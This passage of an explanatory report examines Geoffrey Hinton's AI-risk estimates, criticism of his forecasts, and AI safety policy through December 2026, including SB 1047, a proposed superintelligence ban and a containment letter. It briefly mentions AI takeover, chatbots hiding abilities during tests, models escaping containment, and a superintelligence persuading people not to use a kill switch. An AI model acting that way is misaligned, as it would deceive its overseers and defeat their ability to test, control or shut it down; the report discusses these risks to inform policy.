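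Hinton's 10–20% already takes his colleagues' estimates into account, so it is not independent of theirs. He seems to have reached a much higher number from his own arguments about subgoals and digital intelligence, though someone who hears 10–20% in an interview will probably assume that it is what he concludes from them.

He has also given the same percentage for different events. On BBC Radio 4 it was the chance of extinction, and on CBS it was the chance that AI would take over. sozai.app's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns*, a transcript of a December 2025 CNN interview, also gives 10–20% for takeover. If AI could take over and leave people alive, as Hinton's benevolent superintelligence would, takeover must be more likely than extinction by takeover. The two estimates can be equal only if takeover would almost always lead to extinction, or if he is rounding very loosely.

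Hinton was more specific on Newsnight in May 2024, giving a 50% chance that people would have to confront AI trying to take over within 5 to 20 years. If the chance that AI succeeds in taking over during a similar period is 10–20%, an attempt would have a 20–40% chance of success. Hinton has not presented his view this way, but it would explain how someone could be so worried about AI and still think people would probably keep control.

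### What 10–20% means per year

If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over 30 years would be about 0.35% a year:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/30) ≈ 0.0035

If the risk were spread evenly over thirty years, a 10% chance would be about 0.35% a year and a 20% chance about 0.74%. These are roughly the average American's chances of dying in a given year in their mid-forties and mid-fifties. Hinton has never said that the risk is spread evenly, and he is worried mainly about systems that don't exist yet. If there were no danger for the first ten years, the same 10–20% would mean a risk of about 0.5–1.1% a year over the remaining twenty.

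The period can matter as much as the percentage. Hinton's July 2025 estimate of 20% over 20 years comes to 1.1% a year, 1.5 times the rate for 20% over 30 years. If he meant his September 2026 estimate of 10% to cover ten years, that is about 1.05% a year, three times the rate for 10% over 30 years. If he shortened the period but kept the percentage, headlines that gave only the percentage would not show that he was describing a much more immediate danger.

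### Huang's attack and the bus

Huang dismissed all of these figures. He told Klein that the 10% was "not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", as Scribner reported. He thought such predictions were harmful, for instance because they scared young people out of going to college. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang believes AI companies should not release models they can't control.

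Huang sells the chips that AI companies use, so he has a lot to lose if governments slow them down, but he could still be right about the number. Two Princeton computer scientists without that financial interest, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a more careful version of the same objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from orbits and craters. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters can rely only on personal judgement. Nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at this kind of judgement, because success at predicting elections, for example, does not show skill at predicting something that has never happened.

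Hinton agrees with much of this. He told Thompson that such numbers were "all just gut feelings", and in August 2026 he told CNN that they were a "wild guess". Asked that month about life in ten years' time, he said nobody had any idea (Fore, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*). He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what to do without a reliable number. They think governments should not use such estimates to justify costly restrictions, while he thinks being unable to rule out a disaster is reason enough to take precautions.

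Hinton answered Huang in the Guardian in October. He said he was not predicting anything specific, and that if you were told a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus", as quoted by Constantin. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 10% is too small to worry about. The exact figure may not matter much, because most people would also refuse a bus with a 1% chance of crashing.

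The bus comparison does not answer Huang's complaint that Hinton had no basis for the 10%. A passenger has reason to believe a warning about a bus, because buses have crashed before and a mechanic can inspect the brakes. The comparison also overlooks that people who gave up advanced AI would lose any medicines it might have discovered, while a passenger can wait for the next bus. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton himself said in the October podcast that people should not refuse to use AI because of the risks. His position is closer to asking for AI to be checked for safety while people continue to use it.

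### The radiologists

"All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang told Klein. Critics always mention one Hinton made at a conference in Toronto in late 2016. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down, and said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but added that it might be ten.

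Both deadlines have passed. AI is now common in radiology, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for the field. Most do a narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke or measuring a lump, and a radiologist still writes the report. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk so that most needed only one radiologist instead of the usual two. The radiologists using it found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read.

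None of this has put radiologists out of work. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses a lot of AI, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. In September 2025, Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year and that average pay had reached $520,000. Huang says AI has increased the demand for radiologists, because they bring in more money for hospitals when they work faster. That is possible, but an ageing population also needs more scans.

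In July 2025 Hinton told Thompson that he had been talking only about interpreting images, and had expected AI to read most of them within about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them". This account is milder than his 2016 statement, which did not mention radiologists checking anything. He said he had been wrong by about a factor of three, partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession was. That would put the date at around 2031, but he declined to commit to it. His advice on training was worse than his forecast, because specialists take years to train and hospitals that followed it would have been short of radiologists just as demand was growing.

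In *Fool's Expertise* (The Observation Deck, 2026), the engineer Bryan Cantrill argues that Hinton's radiology forecast was wrong because he did not know what radiologists do all day, and that he makes the same mistake when he predicts doom. Cantrill overstates the forecast by describing it as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, but his criticism is fair. Hinton knew how well networks could learn to read images but knew too little about hospitals, and forecasts about AI takeover also depend on how institutions behave.

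In 2015 Hinton thought human-level AI would come no sooner than 2070, which now looks far too late. He underestimated AI's general progress, though he had expected too much of one use of it, and this is a reason to put wide margins on both sides of his dates.

### How other forecasters compare

Hinton's latest date falls between those of two groups that forecast AI progress in more detail. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down a lot. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The second milestone is closer to Hinton's superintelligence, since the first covers only one profession.

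The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for a third milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Both dates assume that the milestone will be reached this century, and allowing for the chance that it won't be would make them later.

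Different definitions explain some of this gap. "Every occupation" is a demanding standard, because one profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. But AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would surely outperform good professionals in nearly all desk jobs, so the two groups also disagree about the pace of progress. If Hinton's "10 years or less" refers to superintelligence, he expects it by about 2036, well after the AI Futures Project's dates and more than a decade before the panel's.

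Hinton's public estimate of the danger, 10–20%, is high but not unusual. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Between 38% and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a much lower median estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. They had a better record than most AI researchers at forecasting ordinary events, but no more experience of AI smarter than humans.

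## What has he asked governments to do, and what came of it?

Hinton has asked governments for independent safety testing of powerful AI, international rules, and a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. He has usually done so by signing appeals that others organised. California's legislature passed the most detailed bill he backed, but the governor vetoed it. By early December 2026 the US Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models.

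### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023, four weeks after the news that Hinton had left Google, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement for experts to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not estimate the probability of extinction or propose any law.

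The Center organised the statement, and Hinton signed it. His name comes first, but the list seems to start with the most prominent people. Bengio is second, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously, and the signatures did show that. But the heads of three leading AI companies could sign because the statement did not commit them to anything.

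The March 2023 letter, which Hinton did not sign, had gone further by calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organised the letter. Hinton told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. That reason no longer applied once he left Google, but his other objection, that China would gain a lead, applies to any ban that other countries do not join.

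A year later, Hinton backed more specific demands in a *Science* paper he co-wrote on managing extreme AI risks, which the University of Oxford announced in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). He and his co-authors wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They wrote that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to halt that development if worrying abilities appeared.

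### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener had introduced a milder measure, SB 1047, in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that many operations, so the bill mainly applied to the next generation of models. It also covered modified versions of these models if the extra training was extensive and cost more than $10 million.

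The bill would have required developers to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan before training it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. They could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers.

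California's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused serious harm, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones.

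On 7 August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's legislative leaders in support of the bill. Their letter, which TIME published, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence. Hinton was one of four authors, so the letter is better evidence of his own views than a statement with hundreds of signatures. In a separate endorsement he said legislation needed "real teeth".

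Some researchers thought the bill would damage their field. Fei-Fei Li, who later criticised Hinton's "maternal instincts" proposal, argued that developers would stop publishing their models' weights if they could be held liable for what other people did with them. Universities and small companies depend on those weights. Legislators addressed part of this objection by requiring a shutdown switch only for copies under the developer's control, but the worry about liability remained.

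Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, thought lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, much as they set safety rules for blenders and not for electric motors. That approach works well for harms from a particular product but less well for Hinton's main worry, because an AI agent that sought control would be dangerous in any product.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including the removal of a proposed new regulator. It then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

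Both houses passed SB 1047 in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. Newsom was right that training cost is only a rough guide to danger. But if small models can also be dangerous, that is a reason to cover them too, and he vetoed a bill that would at least have covered the largest.

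Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, after taking advice from a panel that Li helped lead. Large developers must publish their safety policies, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it does not require a shutdown switch or an annual outside audit, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The four professors had called SB 1047 the bare minimum, so SB 53 falls short of their standard.

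### Red lines and a conditional ban

Hinton addressed his next two appeals to governments in general. In September 2025 he joined more than 200 signatories in asking them to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the appeal in a speech at the UN General Assembly's High-Level Week, according to CoinGeek.

The signatories wanted to prohibit certain uses of AI and certain behaviours, such as a system copying itself without human involvement. They left most of the details to others. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a suggested process in which countries draft red lines, scientists publish standards that inspectors can verify, and international forums endorse them before governments negotiate a binding treaty. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not concluded a treaty.

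Hinton had not supported the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, but in October 2025 he signed a stronger statement from the institute. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", CyberScoop reported. Under the statement, governments should lift the prohibition only if scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and if the public strongly supports going ahead.

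The other signatories included Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. This mix suggests that the prohibition appealed well beyond one party or profession, but no government has adopted it.

### The Senate briefing

On 16 September 2026 Hinton took his warning to the US Senate, at a private briefing that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, had arranged for members of both parties. Curi (2026) first reported the briefing in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated that summer's attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from OpenAI,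 Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, so senators heard from people who were already worried, with no company there to challenge them.

As he left, Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" to set limits, according to Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. An automatically generated summary attached to that article credits him with proposing a law to build shutdown mechanisms into advanced models. That is hard to reconcile with his comment to CNN the same week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, as reported in The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). His doubts fit his argument that a superintelligence could persuade people not to use the switch.

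The kill-switch bill before the Senate that week came from John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. It would have given companies, not the government, control of the switch, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Paul said Congress needed more facts and asked whether every search engine would need a switch.

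The House was no quicker to act. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that the full House had not voted on any of them by the day after the briefing.

A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Hinton's visit does not appear to have prompted the bill, since Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had reported Sanders's plan for a ban six days before the briefing. The bill goes further than the statement Hinton signed, which allows for a ban to be lifted. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described the bill's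 ban as permanent.

### The October 2026 letter

On 13 October Hinton joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in calling for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. Containment means keeping a model away from outside computers during testing. The body would set containment standards and keep a register of failures, which it would eventually make public, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The signatories wanted developers to adopt strict standards immediately, without waiting for governments to create the body.

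Hinton was again a signatory. Another signatory, University of Toronto professor David Lie, said that during the drafting the scientists had consulted people in both AI and security because they were worried about models breaking out during tests (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

The scientists argued in their letter that voluntary promises were not enough. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed a White House accord on safety that had no formal means of enforcement. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days before the letter that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was more receptive to the general idea. Before the letter, he had suggested an international "technology stability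 board" that would regulate testing and collect incident reports. By early December, governments had not set up the body that the scientists wanted.

LeCun did not sign and blamed the incidents mainly on bad engineering. Even if he is right, that is a weak argument against the letter, because containment standards are meant to prevent bad engineering.

### A steering wheel and a medicine

Hinton argued for AI regulation to American state legislators in Chicago in July 2026. He compared AI to a car already moving and asked them to think of regulation as its steering wheel, according to Strategies 360, a consultancy. AI companies often describe regulation as a brake on innovation. Hinton urged the legislators not to accept the industry's case against it, Hendrix (2026) reported in *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*. He also talked about job losses, corporate power and the tax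 revenue that states could lose to automation.

The comparison is useful because many rules affect what companies build more than how fast they build it. But it understates how much regulation can slow companies down. Safety tests take time, and a test that can never delay a release offers little protection.

Hinton's comparison with drug approval is more realistic about the cost. Before a pharmaceutical company can sell a new medicine, it has to run trials, usually over several years, and a regulator has to decide that the evidence of safety and benefit is good enough. Under a similar rule, AI developers would have to show that a model was acceptably safe before releasing it, instead of leaving the public to discover the problems.

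AI is harder to test than a medicine if, as Hinton thinks, chatbots sometimes hide their abilities during tests. Approval before sale could also come too late, since a model can escape while its developer is still testing it. Drug regulators deal with a similar problem by controlling the first human trials as well as sales, and AI regulators could also set rules for early testing.

Hinton also wants government evaluators who are independent of AI companies. A company that tests its own model has a financial reason to find it safe. Government evaluators would have less reason to favor that result, but they still need access to unreleased models, highly skilled staff and some power to act on what they find. Access can depend on politics. Until October 2026, the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, according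 to Reuters.

### Does this fit with a ban?

Hinton's steering wheel comparison and his call for a prohibition can fit together, though they seem to conflict, if they cover different systems. Governments could regulate today's AI while banning the development of superintelligence, and evaluators could warn them when a model was getting close to it. Drug approval is a kind of conditional ban, because selling a new medicine is illegal until a regulator approves it.

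The superintelligence statement is still much stricter than drug law. It would prohibit development, whereas pharmaceutical companies may develop and test unapproved drugs under supervision. It also requires a broad scientific consensus and public support, but a regulator can approve a drug without public support and even if some experts distrust it. The statement does not explain who would judge whether there was a consensus, or how researchers could show that superintelligence was safe without doing some of the work that the ban might prohibit.

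Hinton's old objection about China also applies to the ban, since countries that ignored the ban could pull ahead. An argument he made in Shanghai in July 2025 partly answers this objection. He said governments would not cooperate on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, which they use against each other, but could cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, which none of them wants. He compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union working together to avoid nuclear war. Even with this shared interest, a government might still race ahead if it believed it could control superintelligence and its rivals could not.

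Hinton's support for the ban is also in some tension with his belief that people will not stop developing AI. He may think a ban is desirable but unlikely, in which case it makes sense to support one while also looking for ways to make superintelligence benevolent.

### Would rules help the biggest companies?

Large companies can afford regulation more easily than small ones. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million per model, that adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.5% to a $1 billion one. Rules that discourage developers from publishing weights would also leave small companies more dependent on their biggest competitors. In October 2023 Ng accused large technology companies of promoting fears of extinction to get rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. LeCun told Tegmark that Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark himself were giving ammunition to people lobbying for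 a ban on open research.

Hinton replied on Twitter that his case did not fit this "conspiracy theory", because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. That is a fair defence of his motives, but it does not show what the rules would do. The fight over SB 1047 is better evidence. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought it would protect them from competition. Its $100 million threshold also meant that it directly covered almost no small companies.

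Hinton opposes releasing the weights of the most powerful models, and has compared doing so to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. He accepts that restricting release would reduce competition, which is one of his critics' concerns. Anyone who shares his view of the danger will probably think the restriction is worth it, but people who think the danger is remote would expect it to slow useful research for very little benefit.

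Hinton's allies often answer the complaint that regulation stifles innovation by saying that AI is barely regulated. Russell said in the University of Oxford announcement that there were more regulations on sandwich shops than on AI companies. In 2024 that was a good argument against having no rules, but it does not show that any particular rule would do more good than harm.

### Congress in December 2026

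Members of Congress have now put forward three substantial bills on the most advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared on 4 December. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and how binding the rules are:

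| Bill | Main sponsor | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding standards, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast AI improves |

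The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Hinton's call for government evaluators, and the MONITOR Act comes closest to his comparison with drug approval. That resemblance is not evidence that he influenced either bill, since many others have asked for the same things. The SAFE AI Act would not ban superintelligence outright, but Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

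The White House has meanwhile given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law on 1 January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028, about ten months after Hinton's "maybe a year" ends.
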